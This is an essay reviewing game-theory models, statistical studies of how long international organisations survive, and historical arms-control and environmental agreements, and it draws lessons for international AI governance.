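*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies this logic to artificial superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any one state develops it. The mechanism is plausible, but it depends on how much a war would destroy. If war destroyed half the value of what the states were fighting over, as a nuclear war easily could, no shift in the odds of winning would be large enough in Powell's model to make attacking worthwhile for a patient state. Sabotage is a more likely danger because it destroys less. A gradual shift is also safer than a sudden one, since the two states can adjust the terms of their agreement along the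 way.

Powell's argument implies that states could bargain over a decisive lead in AI even if it cannot be divided. Two states could draw lots for an indivisible prize, with the same odds as in a war, and both would do better on average because they would avoid the destruction. The difficulty is that the loser would have no reason to accept the result.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Inspections can expose secret cheating and cost much less than an arms race. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states often refuse them because inspectors may also learn where a state's forces are weak.

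In their model, one state might arm and another monitors it. Monitoring has to be good enough to deter cheating, but not so revealing that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal. If no level of monitoring meets both requirements, the states cannot make a deal. If monitoring revealed nothing that could be exploited, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the states could allow more inspection.

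Coe and Vaynman's clearest example is Iraq in the 1990s. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, partly because the office that had hidden the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had something to hide. Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in arms talks between the world wars and during the Cold War. The three arms races account for almost 40 percent of world military spending over two centuries, so the problem is important, but three cases are too few to show how often it is the main obstacle.

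The trade-off is worse when a forbidden activity resembles a permitted one or takes place alongside other secrets. Both conditions apply to AI. The same chips can train a commercial model or a military one, and an inspector who examines a training run closely enough to tell the difference might learn valuable techniques. Governments could more easily verify a limit on the size of data centres, which are hard to hide, than a limit on what developers train models to do.

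Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party trusted by both sides could help if it reported only whether a state was complying. Better remote sensing would also reduce the need for inspectors. In the 1980s, American negotiators proposed a sensor that could detect banned missiles leaving a Soviet factory without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

### Capabilities that accumulate

In the retaliation game, every year starts from the same position, but in AI development, what a state learns this year still helps it next year. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a race in which knowledge carries over. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states with civilian nuclear technology while checking that they are not building weapons.

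Two states, a leader and a laggard, decide in each period whether to do research. Research costs money and sometimes produces a discovery, which brings immediate benefits. It can also cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery might produce "transformative AI", but nobody knows in advance which one will. The state that develops it first receives a benefit in every later period, while the other suffers a loss.

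A leader and a laggard can avoid a race if the laggard gives up research and the leader shares some of its older discoveries. Each time the leader discovers something new, it hands over one earlier discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the deal, both stop cooperating for good. The laggard gives up its chance of winning, but it gets free technology and faces fewer accidents.

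Whether the deal holds depends on how far ahead the leader is. In one of their examples, it holds only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the laggard would rather try to overtake. With a gap of three or more, the leader is confident enough of winning that it stops sharing. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It does not always arise, because a laggard that is far behind will stay out of the race anyway if the immediate benefits of research are low enough.

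Higher stakes can also help. When Stafford and Trager cut the loser's penalty in this example from 4 points per period to 1, no deal was possible at any gap, because the leader no longer had enough to fear from a race. In the retaliation game above, by contrast, a larger prize made cooperation harder. The results differ because sharing technology lets the leader make certain of winning, which matters more when losing is worse.

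The model also shows why paying the laggard to stay out can fail where sharing technology succeeds. Under a cash deal, the leader keeps pulling ahead until the laggard is too far behind to threaten a race and the leader no longer has a reason to pay. A laggard that foresees this may refuse the deal at the start. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise. Some deals hold even when one side cannot observe whether the other is cheating.

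These results are suggestive, but a policymaker could not easily use them, because nobody knows how to count discoveries in AI or tell a gap of two from a gap of three. The model also leaves out war and sabotage, which a player that is behind might consider if it expected to lose permanently. Most importantly, the model covers who reaches transformative AI and how safely, but it ends there, so it cannot show whether the agreement would affect how states govern the technology afterwards.

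### Expiry dates and renegotiation

*Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos, 2001) models states that are unsure at first who will gain most from an agreement, learn this from experience and can then renegotiate. The more uncertain they are at the start, the more likely they are to want an agreement with a limited duration and a set time for revising it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty fits this pattern, because its parties at first agreed to it for 25 years.

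Renegotiation is less useful when outcomes vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement, because the parties then learn little about its effects. This could be a serious problem for AI agreements. If dangerous incidents became rarer after a treaty, the cause might be the treaty or better-designed models.

If Fearon's bargaining model is right, an expiry date also gives states less reason to hold out over terms, since the terms will apply for only five years. But an expiry date does not solve the commitment problem. A state that expects to be much stronger in five years can use the renegotiation to demand better terms, and its rival will know this when signing.

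Bowen, Lammert and Levkun (2025), in *Dynamics of Risky Agreements*, study agreements that any party can leave at any time. One party benefits more than the other, but they learn which one only as disputes arise. Such agreements can last longer or end sooner than is best for the parties jointly. Vague terms make them last longer by slowing this learning, while precedents can end them earlier by revealing who is losing. A vague AI declaration might therefore survive for years mainly because nobody has tried to apply it to a hard case.

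### Assumptions about states and payoffs

Most of these models treat each state as a single decision-maker. But companies do much of the research in AI, and a government may want to keep an agreement that its companies want to escape. Elections can also bring in a government that is less predictable and wants different things, whereas Fearon treats the risk of a change of government as one more reason to discount the future. Powell notes that shifts of power between factions inside a state can cause a war that unified states would have avoided.

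The models also assume that the players know the payoffs, or at least their possible range. The United States misjudged why Iraq was resisting inspections even after years of dealing with it. Governments know much less about what a decisive lead in AI would be worth, and in the calculations above, raising that value from 10 points to 100 leads to a very different conclusion about the same agreement.

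Meeting the condition for cooperation makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If each state expects the other to race every year, racing is its best response, however patient it is. The mathematics does not determine which expectation will prevail, but earlier diplomacy might influence it. Fearon suggests that repeated negotiations within an institution create precedents that later negotiators can settle on when several deals would work. Early agreements would then help shape later ones, but his model does not include this effect because it fixes the possible deals before bargaining starts.

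## Statistical studies of how long international organisations survive

Game theory can show when states are able to keep an agreement, but finding out how often they have done so requires historical evidence. The best records are of formal organisations, which have a founding treaty or similar agreement, at least three member states and a permanent secretariat. *What kills international organisations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2021) covers 561 of them, the oldest of which is the commission that has overseen shipping on the Rhine since 1815.

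The original version of this dataset follows 561 organisations founded by 2005 up to 2015. By then 218 of them, or 39 percent, had ended, at an average age of 23 years. Theories in which institutions last because they are hard to replace do not predict so many endings, although none specifies a rate that would disprove it.

### The risk in the first twenty years

Of the 218 organisations that ended, 47 did so within ten years of their founding and about 111, or 51 percent, within twenty. The 51 percent overstates a new organisation's risk of ending within twenty years because it leaves out the survivors. Of all 561 organisations, about 8 percent ended in their first ten years and about 20 percent in their first twenty.

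The 20 percent is a lower bound. An organisation founded in 2000 was fifteen years old when the data ended in 2015, so the dataset would miss its closure at eighteen. The 8 percent may also be slightly low. The dataset counts an organisation as ended only after ten years without activity, so one that began in 2003 and stopped meeting in 2008 would still have counted as surviving in 2015.

The average age of 23 is misleading too, because it covers only organisations that have already ended. *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) allows for organisations that still exist, and estimates a median lifespan of about 65 years from a sample of 150.

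All these averages combine calm periods with violent ones. According to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, about 6 percent of existing organisations ended between 1979 and 1988, compared with 18 percent in the decade after the Cold War, 27 percent around the Second World War and 35 percent between 1914 and 1923. States founded most of the 561 organisations after 1945, so anyone who applies the 8 percent to a new AI organisation assumes that the next ten years will resemble the postwar decades.

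### Endings in which the work continues

An organisation can end while its work goes on elsewhere. The dataset distinguishes five ways of ending:

- Succession (61 organisations) means that a new body formally takes over some or all of the work, as the United Nations did from the League of Nations.
- Dissolution (58) means that the members decide to close the organisation, as the Warsaw Pact's members did in 1991.
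- Disuse (48) means that the organisation does nothing for ten years, whether or not it still exists on paper.
- Merger or absorption (40) means that the organisation joins another, as when ELDO and ESRO became the European Space Agency.
- Expiry (4) means that the founding treaty runs out, as that of the European Coal and Steel Community did in 2002.

Another body took over in 101 cases, nearly half of all endings. About 110 organisations, or 20 percent of all those founded, ended without a formal successor. Organisations therefore ended about twice as often as their functions did. Seven endings remain unclassified.

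Dijkstra and Debre (2022), in *The Death of Major International Organizations*, put the share that ended without a successor somewhat higher, at 26 percent (140 of 534). Part of the difference comes from judgement calls, such as treating the League of Nations as having died although the United Nations took over several of its functions.

The categories are also only a rough guide to whether an organisation's work continued. ELDO counts as merged, although little of its work continued in the new agency. An earlier conference of independent African states became redundant after 1963 because of the Organisation of African Unity. Nobody formally transferred its functions, so it counts as having fallen into disuse, even though African states were cooperating more than before.

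The 61 successions fit poorly with the view of Jupille and colleagues, who expect states to create a new institution only when they cannot use or change an old one. Members may start again when the old rules let a single state block reform. If so, the rigidity that was supposed to protect the old organisation would be the reason it ended.

### Which organisations last

Researchers compare organisations using hazard analysis. The hazard is the chance that an organisation still operating at a given age will end in the following year. If 200 organisations reach the age of ten and four of them end before turning eleven, the hazard at ten is 2 percent. Researchers can also include organisations that still exist, without having to guess when they will end. An organisation founded in 2000 and still operating in 2015 provides fifteen years of evidence.

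Most of these studies use the Cox model:

hazard at age t = h₀(t) × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is the risk of ending at age t for a reference organisation, each x is a feature such as a security mandate, and each b measures how strongly that feature is associated with ending. The hazard ratio is e^b. A ratio of 2 means twice the yearly risk of an otherwise similar organisation, and a ratio of 0.5 means half.

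Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, reran Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's model on 485 organisations from 1909 to 2014, counting those with successors as survivors. Their coefficients imply these ratios:

| Feature | Compared with | Hazard ratio | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical or scientific mandate | Economic mandate | 0.47 | 0.25 to 0.90 |
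| General-purpose mandate | Economic mandate | 0.17 | 0.04 to 0.84 |
| Security mandate | Economic mandate | 1.75 | 0.93 to 3.3 |
| European membership | Global membership | 8.5 | 0.98 to 73 |
| First World War | Other years | 9.1 | 4.4 to 19 |

The intervals are wide because few organisations end in any given year. For instance, the data show fairly clearly that technical bodies outlast economic ones, but not whether their risk of ending is a quarter or three-quarters lower.

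On these estimates, a security organisation is almost four times as likely as a technical one to end without a successor. When Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counts every kind of ending, the ratio falls to a little over two to one. Technical bodies often end by merging or by passing their work to a new organisation, whereas security bodies usually just close. That makes sense, because countries at odds still need to deliver mail and agree on weights and measures, but an alliance has little to do once its enemy is gone. Of the 45 organisations that survived 1939 to 1949, 19 had existed before the First World War, and 14 of those still operate. Most of them deal with standards, scientific research or post.

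Working on a technical subject protects an organisation less when its rules decide who gets paid. The International Copyright Organization, founded in 1952, had 14 members on four continents and dealt with a technical subject in a calm period, so its statistical odds of survival would have been good. It ended in 1971 after developing countries, which mostly imported books, rejected copyright rules that favoured book-exporting countries. Common safety tests for AI models could cause a similar dispute.

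Organisations with more members also last longer. Between 1968 and 1978, the organisations that survived averaged 28 members and those that ended averaged eight. Size may protect an organisation, since a dispute between two members can paralyse a body of five but seldom one of 150. But successful organisations also attract members and failing ones lose them, so success probably explains some of the difference in size. Size seems to have mattered less in the 1940s, when survivors averaged 23 members and the rest averaged 20.

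The findings on scope are contradictory. General-purpose organisations have a low hazard in the table above, and the original analysis found that broad organisations last longer, perhaps because they can drop one activity and start another. However, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni later compared organisations that survived the 1940s and 1970s with those that did not, and found that neither a broad remit nor centralised powers clearly protected them.

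Geopolitical conflict is the best-supported cause of international organisations ending. Between 1914 and 1923, 46 percent of non-technical organisations ended but only 11 percent of technical ones, and around the Second World War the rates were 38 and 16 percent. During the Great Depression, however, technical organisations ended slightly more often than others, possibly because their members stopped funding them.

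Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also argues that new organisations are especially vulnerable in turbulent times, because members have not yet adapted to them. The figures support this less well than the text suggests. In the 1940s, 55 percent of organisations under ten years old ended, double the overall rate. But between 1914 and 1923 young organisations were no more likely to end than older ones, and in the decade after the Cold War they were less likely to, with 10 percent ending compared with 18 percent overall. There is firmer evidence that risk generally falls with age, though part of the decline occurs because weak organisations close early and leave the strong ones behind.

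### Staff and flexible rules

Debre and Dijkstra asked whether an organisation's design affects its survival. Of the 150 organisations they studied, 89 still existed in 2014, 36 had died, 16 had been replaced by a new body and nine had joined an existing one.

The size of the secretariat made the biggest difference. In the main model for the years since 1945, the yearly risk of dying for an organisation with more than 50 staff was about a tenth of that for a smaller one. Over the whole period since 1815, it was about a quarter. Staff can broker compromises, find new sources of money and look for new work. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, many people thought the IMF had outlived its usefulness, but its staff then helped give it a new role lending to rich countries as well as poor ones.

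The effect is probably smaller than these numbers suggest. Member states hire more staff for organisations they value, so a large secretariat may be a sign of support that would have kept the organisation going anyway. Exact staff numbers were also missing for a third of the sample, mostly organisations that had failed. When Debre and Dijkstra found no sign of a sizeable staff in the literature, they classed the organisation as small, which could have put some poorly documented failures in the wrong group.

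Only four large organisations in the sample died. The League of Nations, the Rhineland Commission and Comecon (the Soviet bloc's economic organisation) ended in major upheavals. The fourth, the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, dealt with computing and closed because its field was changing rapidly and UNESCO (the UN's education and science agency) was competing with it. This is only one case, but it is the closest in subject to AI, and it suggests that fast technical change can end even a well-staffed organisation.

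Debre and Dijkstra found that organisations with clauses letting members withdraw, amend the treaty or renegotiate it after a set time were about as likely to die as those without them. With only 36 deaths to study, they could easily have missed a moderate effect. Negotiators often fight hard for such clauses, and both Koremenos and Cihon et al. see advantages in them. Organisations with majority voting had a higher risk of dying in roughly their first ten years and a lower risk afterwards.

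Different features predicted replacement by a new body. Organisations with stronger institutions, such as procedures for settling disputes, had about a fifth of the risk of being replaced. Those whose members voted very differently at the United Nations had a higher risk. Disagreement among members may therefore lead them to replace an organisation more often than to give up on cooperation.

### When members leave

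States announced more than 400 withdrawals from international organisations between 1913 and 2022. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no general link between these withdrawals and the end of the organisation. Between 1919 and 2011, the United States announced that it would leave 12 organisations. All 12 survived, and the United States later rejoined six.

"No link" here means that the evidence is too thin to show one. The estimated hazard ratio for the year after a withdrawal is about 1.6, with an interval from 0.4 to 6.4, so the data are compatible with a withdrawal halving the risk or multiplying it by six.

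The departure of a founding member is linked to a higher risk of closure, about five times the usual level, though the interval runs from 1.4 to 20 times. Founders may take an organisation's legitimacy with them, or they may leave because it is already failing. Several founders left the Warsaw Pact shortly before it ended, but the end of the Cold War caused both their departures and the pact's closure.

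Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also report that an organisation is more likely to survive after an economically powerful member leaves. This result deserves little weight as it stands. The estimated risk of ending falls almost to zero, very probably only because no organisation in the data happened to end in the year after a powerful member announced it was leaving. Over a longer period, five of the 51 organisations that lost a powerful member did end. That is still few, and the case studies help to explain why.

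In 1995 the United States announced that it would leave the UN's industrial development agency, which lost a quarter of its budget. The agency cut staff and restructured, Britain and Germany decided to stay because of the reforms, and Denmark and Switzerland promised extra money. By contrast, the International Bauxite Association closed a few years after Australia announced its departure in 1991. Australia mined 30 percent of the world's bauxite, and without its largest producer the association had too little influence on the market to continue.

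If the United States left the network of AI safety institutes, the result could resemble the bauxite case, because so many of the models worth testing are American. But about 40 percent of the withdrawals in the data were temporary, so the remaining members might keep the network open in the hope that a later administration would rejoin.

### Organisations that exist but do little

Some surviving organisations barely function. Dijkstra and Debre report that the political scientist Julia Gray studied international economic organisations and found that only about half were working. The rest were dead or what Gray calls "zombies", which continue to operate but make no progress on their mandates. The share of organisations that have ended, 39 percent, therefore understates the share that have stopped being useful.

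Inactivity can also be temporary. The Arab Maghreb Union, a group of North African states, stopped convening meetings in 1994 when Libya refused to take its turn as president. A researcher applying the ten-year rule in 2005 would have classified it as dead, but it resumed its activities in 2012.

Dijkstra and Debre found that 10 percent of major international organisations had died, compared with 33 percent of minor ones. They class an organisation as major if it has many members, strong institutions or a substantial staff. The organisations people remember are mostly major ones, so an impression formed from the UN or NATO will make international organisations seem more durable than they are.

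Reinsberg (2024), in *Institutional overlap and the survival of intergovernmental organisations*, studied 534 organisations and found that those whose tasks and subjects overlapped more with those of existing bodies were more likely to survive, but only where the bodies had members in common. The association was strongest among organisations dominated by powerful states. Overlap might be expected to have the opposite effect and kill off weaker organisations, since several bodies then compete for the same governments' money and attention.

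Reinsberg explains this by arguing that governments like having a choice of forum, so they have a reason to keep several open. If this is right, the crowding of AI governance that Klein and Patrick describe may help individual bodies last even as it weakens their influence.

Even an active organisation may fail to achieve its aims. In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies of the effects of international treaties and concluded that most treaties, except those on trade and finance, had not produced the effects their drafters intended. Enforcement was the only design feature that seemed able to make treaties in other fields more effective. This supports the view of Downs and colleagues that deep cooperation needs enforcement, but governments may agree to enforcement mainly where they already want results, which would also explain the finding. These results do not show whether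 early treaties shape later ones, because later negotiators can still use definitions from a treaty that failed to achieve its drafters' aims.

### Informal forums

Many governments now cooperate without founding a formal organisation. *Cooperation under Autonomy* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2020) lists 149 informal organisations, defined as groups of three or more states whose senior representatives meet repeatedly on the basis of shared expectations, with no treaty and no permanent secretariat. The G7 and G20 are examples. States have founded many such groups since the 1980s, while the growth of formal organisations has levelled off.

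By 2017, only 19 of the 149 informal organisations (13 percent) had ended without a replacement, although an organisation with no treaty or staff should be easy to abandon. Another 36 had become more formal: four had adopted a treaty, 21 had added a secretariat and 11 had done both. The remaining 94 continued as before and were 19 years old on average.

Vabulas and Snidal contrast the 13 percent with a death rate of 34 percent for formal organisations, but this comparison exaggerates the difference. The 34 percent includes formal organisations that merged or had successors, whereas Vabulas and Snidal usually treat an informal group and its replacement as a single group under the newer name. A fairer comparison is with the 20 percent of formal organisations that ended without a successor.

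Even that gap may not be real. Informal organisations are younger on average, so they have had less time to end. Those that stopped after two or three meetings are also hard to find, because they left no treaty or headquarters and often had no website. Vabulas and Snidal acknowledge both problems, and report that counting a group as dead after five inactive years instead of ten raises the rate from 13 to 18 percent.

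The data still show that a forum without staff can last for decades. The G7 still meets, although its first summit, in 1975, was supposed to be a single meeting. The Zangger Committee, which coordinates controls on nuclear exports, was nearly fifty years old when the list appeared. Formal and informal bodies probably end for different reasons, which would explain why these forums lasted even though a large secretariat was found to protect an organisation. A small secretariat needs money every year and may lack the influence to get it, whereas governments have little reason to close a forum that needs only a host and a date.

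A forum that needs little upkeep can also continue with very little purpose. France, Germany and Poland set up the Weimar Triangle in 1991 to help with reconciliation. Ten years later its purpose had changed to supporting Poland's entry into the European Union. After the Polish election of 2015, relations within the group cooled and it lost nearly all of its purpose, but it still existed when Angela Merkel tried to revive it in 2018.

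Some informal groups grow and get results without binding their members to decisions. One example is the Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States launched in 2003 to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction. Its membership has grown sevenfold, and it has organized significant seizures. About a third of informal organisations deal mainly with security, compared with 4 percent of formal ones, probably because governments want to keep control and share secrets without leaving a record. If governments treat advanced AI as a security problem, they may prefer informal groups for the most sensitive work.

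Informal groups rarely become formal organisations quickly. Those that gained both a treaty and a secretariat took more than twenty years on average, and Vabulas and Snidal know of no formal organisation that became informal. A government that accepts a forum on AI today as a step towards a treaty organisation may have to wait until the 2040s for that organisation, unless a crisis speeds up the change.

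### How far the rates apply to AI

Very few AI arrangements would qualify for either dataset. The dataset on formal organisations covers only bodies with at least three member states, which excludes talks between the United States and China. The main members must be states, which excludes company pledges, and the body must have a permanent secretariat, which excludes the summits. Principles and treaties are texts rather than organisations, and both the OECD's principles and the Council of Europe's treaty depend on organisations that have plenty of other work. These texts could remain formally in place for decades even if governments ignored them.

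The formal dataset also excludes bodies created by an existing organisation, such as an AI panel within the United Nations. Between 1981 and 1992, such offshoots ended at a higher rate than organisations that states founded directly. A new UN body on AI may therefore be less likely to survive than the United Nations itself.

The AI summits would probably count as an informal organisation, since senior politicians attend and the meetings recur. The network of AI safety institutes probably would not, because Vabulas and Snidal exclude networks of lower-level officials who deal with technical questions and cannot make broad political commitments for their governments.

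The rates are most useful for a formal AI organisation that governments might found. A reasonable starting estimate is a risk of about 8 percent that it would end within ten years and at least 20 percent within twenty. Worldwide membership, a large staff and mainly technical work would lower those estimates, while a small membership and security tasks would raise them. A body that tested advanced models might be hard to classify, because its work would be technical but the results would matter to armies and companies. A serious conflict between the United States and China could matter more than all of these features.

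Such an estimate also applies only once an organisation exists. The datasets leave out organisations that governments discussed but never founded, and treaties that never attracted enough ratifications. An ambitious AI agreement may be more likely to fail at that stage than to end in its first ten years.

The 13 percent figure is only a loose guide for a summit series, because it covers groups of very different ages and does not give the risk over a fixed period. These studies provide no rate for bilateral talks or company pledges. There is little reason to expect either to last as long as an organisation with a treaty, a budget and a staff, because two governments can end a dialogue by not scheduling the next meeting, and a company can change its policy without consulting anyone.

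## Historical cases of early agreements and what followed them

Case histories can show how an early agreement affected the next one, whereas survival rates show only how often international bodies end. Researchers can follow particular agreements over decades and consider what governments would probably have done without them. The records are long enough to do this for nuclear inspections, the ozone layer, naval armaments and communications satellites. In each field, governments made a first agreement while the technology, or their understanding of it, was still changing, and later had to revise or replace that agreement.

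### The failed plan for atomic energy

In January 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, the UN General Assembly set up a commission to work out how to control atomic energy. An American committee, whose advisers included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspections alone would not be enough. It proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every activity that could lead to a weapon, while states ran power stations under licence. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no state would suddenly be far ahead if the system broke down.

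President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, and Baruch changed it in ways that made Soviet agreement less likely. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the main changes. The Security Council veto would no longer apply to atomic matters, and violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States had given up much of its advantage. The Soviet counterproposal was biased the other way. It required the destruction of all atomic bombs within three months and left each country to punish its own violators. In the final vote, in December 1946, ten countries backed Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

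Zaidi and Dafoe call the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Stalin had already committed to building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union. Many American officials expected the American nuclear monopoly to last for years. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the American bomb project, was still comparing Soviet industry to an oxcart in 1948, a year before the first Soviet test. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda, so better drafting would probably not have saved the plan. There is less evidence about Soviet motives than American ones, but Andrei Gromyko, who presented the Soviet counterproposal, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb.

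The UN dissolved its Atomic Energy Commission in 1952 after the Baruch Plan failed, according to the LessWrong post *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*. The world's stock of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. But *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) points out that smaller agreements, including test bans and non-proliferation rules, eventually followed the plan's failure.

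The idea of international ownership has had little lasting influence. Since 2019 the IAEA has kept a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries that cannot buy it elsewhere. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) lists this reserve and the authority proposed in 1946 as precedents for an AI body that would hold dangerous technology. The reserve resembles that authority but has a much narrower aim, to give countries less reason to enrich uranium themselves. Its founders could easily have thought of it without the 1946 plan.

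### Nuclear inspections

The IAEA opened in 1957 with much weaker powers than the authority proposed in the 1946 plan. Mayhew (2023) explains that its early inspections covered specific items and were meant to stop states from misusing nuclear technology or material that others had supplied. A country that imported one reactor under inspection could build another itself that was not inspected.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 went much further by requiring states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of all their peaceful nuclear material, including material they had produced themselves. The negotiators gave this work to the IAEA instead of creating a new inspectorate, as Jupille and colleagues would expect of governments that already had an acceptable institution.

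The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would probably have existed without the IAEA, because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other. But without the IAEA, the superpowers would have needed another inspector. Euratom, the nuclear agency of the European Communities, already inspected its own members, but the Soviet Union regarded this as self-inspection, and it would have found American inspectors no easier to accept. The IAEA probably did little to make states want the treaty, but it made worldwide inspections much easier to arrange.

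A committee of IAEA members then negotiated the model agreement that sets out what inspectors may do. It gave the agency the right and the duty to ensure that safeguards (its term for inspections and material accounting) cover all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. The committee had considered limiting inspections to the material that a state reported, but rejected the idea. Yet for twenty years inspectors largely kept to that limit, visiting declared sites one at a time and not looking for undeclared material elsewhere. Some governments thought inspectors should do no more than this and objected to "fishing expeditions", according to the IAEA Bulletin (1997). They were also uneasy about inspectors using other countries' intelligence.

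After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a large secret weapons programme in Iraq. The Congressional Research Service (2017) reports that annual visits to the country's declared facilities had almost entirely missed it. In response, the IAEA's board confirmed between 1991 and 1993 that existing agreements allowed the agency to check whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. In 1993 the agency asked to see two additional sites in North Korea, and when North Korea refused, the board reported it to the Security Council.

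New powers for inspectors took longer. In 1997 the board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places, but only in states that choose to accept it. The Congressional Research Service reports that it was in force in 129 countries by 2017. Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* notes that Iran began applying it provisionally in 2016 and stopped in February 2021. Because the protocol is voluntary, a government with something to hide can decline it.

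This is the best evidence in any of the four fields that an early agreement shaped later governance. The drafters' choice of the word "all" had little practical effect for twenty years, but it then allowed the board to widen inspections without a new treaty. North Korea would surely have preferred never to face the demand, and to refuse it, it had to defy an agreement it had already signed. The early arrangement also did harm, because inspectors and governments got used to a narrow practice that the text did not require. They gave it up only after Iraq's defeat in a war exposed a scandal.

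### Ozone

In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments promised to cooperate on research and exchange data, but they did not limit any chemical because they could not agree on what to restrict. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to ban chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in aerosol sprays, which most of them had already done at home. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which its producers were still well below. The negotiators put the dispute aside and passed a resolution to keep talking and, if possible, hold a conference in 1987.

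Two months later, British scientists published their discovery of the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, under which industrial countries would halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999.

The convention probably brought this forward by a year or two, since a negotiating group and a target date were already in place. It is hard to credit the convention with more, because the ozone hole would have alarmed governments anyway and industry was becoming less hostile. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer, said it could develop substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them. American companies expected new rules at home and wanted their foreign competitors to face the same ones.

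The Montreal Protocol's procedure for changing its own limits had more influence. A change to a treaty normally binds only the states that ratify it. Under the protocol, members can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on a chemical already listed, and the new limits bind all members, including those who voted against them. In practice they have always decided by consensus, though the possibility of a vote presumably discourages holdouts. In 1990 they turned the 50 percent cut into a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for industrial countries to 1996.

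Downs and colleagues could reply that substitutes were getting cheaper, so governments were only agreeing to what they would soon have done anyway. That is probably true of the countries that produced the substitutes, but it explains less about the rest of the world. The protocol restricts trade in the listed chemicals with countries outside it, and since 1990 it has had a fund that pays poorer members' additional costs of complying. A government that disliked the new dates would have had to give up both the trade and the funding to escape them.

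The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons, the greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs. These gases do not damage the ozone layer, and the climate treaties already covered them, but governments used the ozone treaty because it already had a reporting system, a fund and long experience with the companies involved. Without the ozone treaty, the European Union and a few others would still have cut these gases under their own laws, but a worldwide schedule seems unlikely. The treaty's voting procedure did not help this time, because adding a new group of chemicals requires an amendment that each country must ratify. Seven years passed between the first formal proposals and the agreement.

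### Battleships

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to limit their battleships. Leicht emphasises in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that the agreement came late. The naval arms race had continued for four years after the First World War despite its expense, and stopped only when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships.

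The treaty fixed the five fleets in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75, which allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000. Japan had asked for more, but American codebreakers were reading the messages between Tokyo and its delegates. The Americans knew that Japan would settle for three-fifths, so they held out for that ratio.

Governments scrapped dozens of ships and built almost no battleships for more than a decade. But the treaty limited only the size of cruisers (10,000 tons) and their guns (8 inches), not their number, and the navies began building cruisers right up to those limits. A conference in 1927 failed to stop this. In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed on limits for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, while France and Italy stayed out of that part of the agreement. The original treaty also allowed navies to turn some unfinished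 hulls into aircraft carriers. Two American and two Japanese carriers that fought in the Second World War began this way, which none of the negotiators had planned.

Many Japanese officers had resented the ratio from the start, and after 1930 they came to dominate the navy. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936. The next year Japan began building the battleship *Yamato*, which displaced more than 60,000 tons. The treaty limit had been 35,000.

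Some restraint was likely even without a treaty, because Congress did not want to pay for all the ships it had authorised and Britain was short of money. The treaty probably deepened that restraint, since each government knew what the others would build. It also turned Japan's weaker position into a formal ranking that the treaty's opponents could campaign against. But Japan was at war in China by 1937, and it is hard to imagine any naval agreement surviving that.

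The idea of limiting navies by a fixed ratio spread even as the naval treaty was failing. In 1935 Britain used such a ratio to approve German rearmament, agreeing that Germany could have a fleet 35 percent the size of Britain's, far more than the Treaty of Versailles allowed.

### Missile treaties

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. American officials also complained that China, which was not a party to the treaty, could build as many of these missiles as it liked.

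Part of the INF Treaty's inspection system outlasted the treaty. The United States set up the On-Site Inspection Agency for the treaty in 1988, then also used it for the first treaty on strategic weapons, START. A larger defence agency absorbed it in 1998 and later did similar work for New START (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024).

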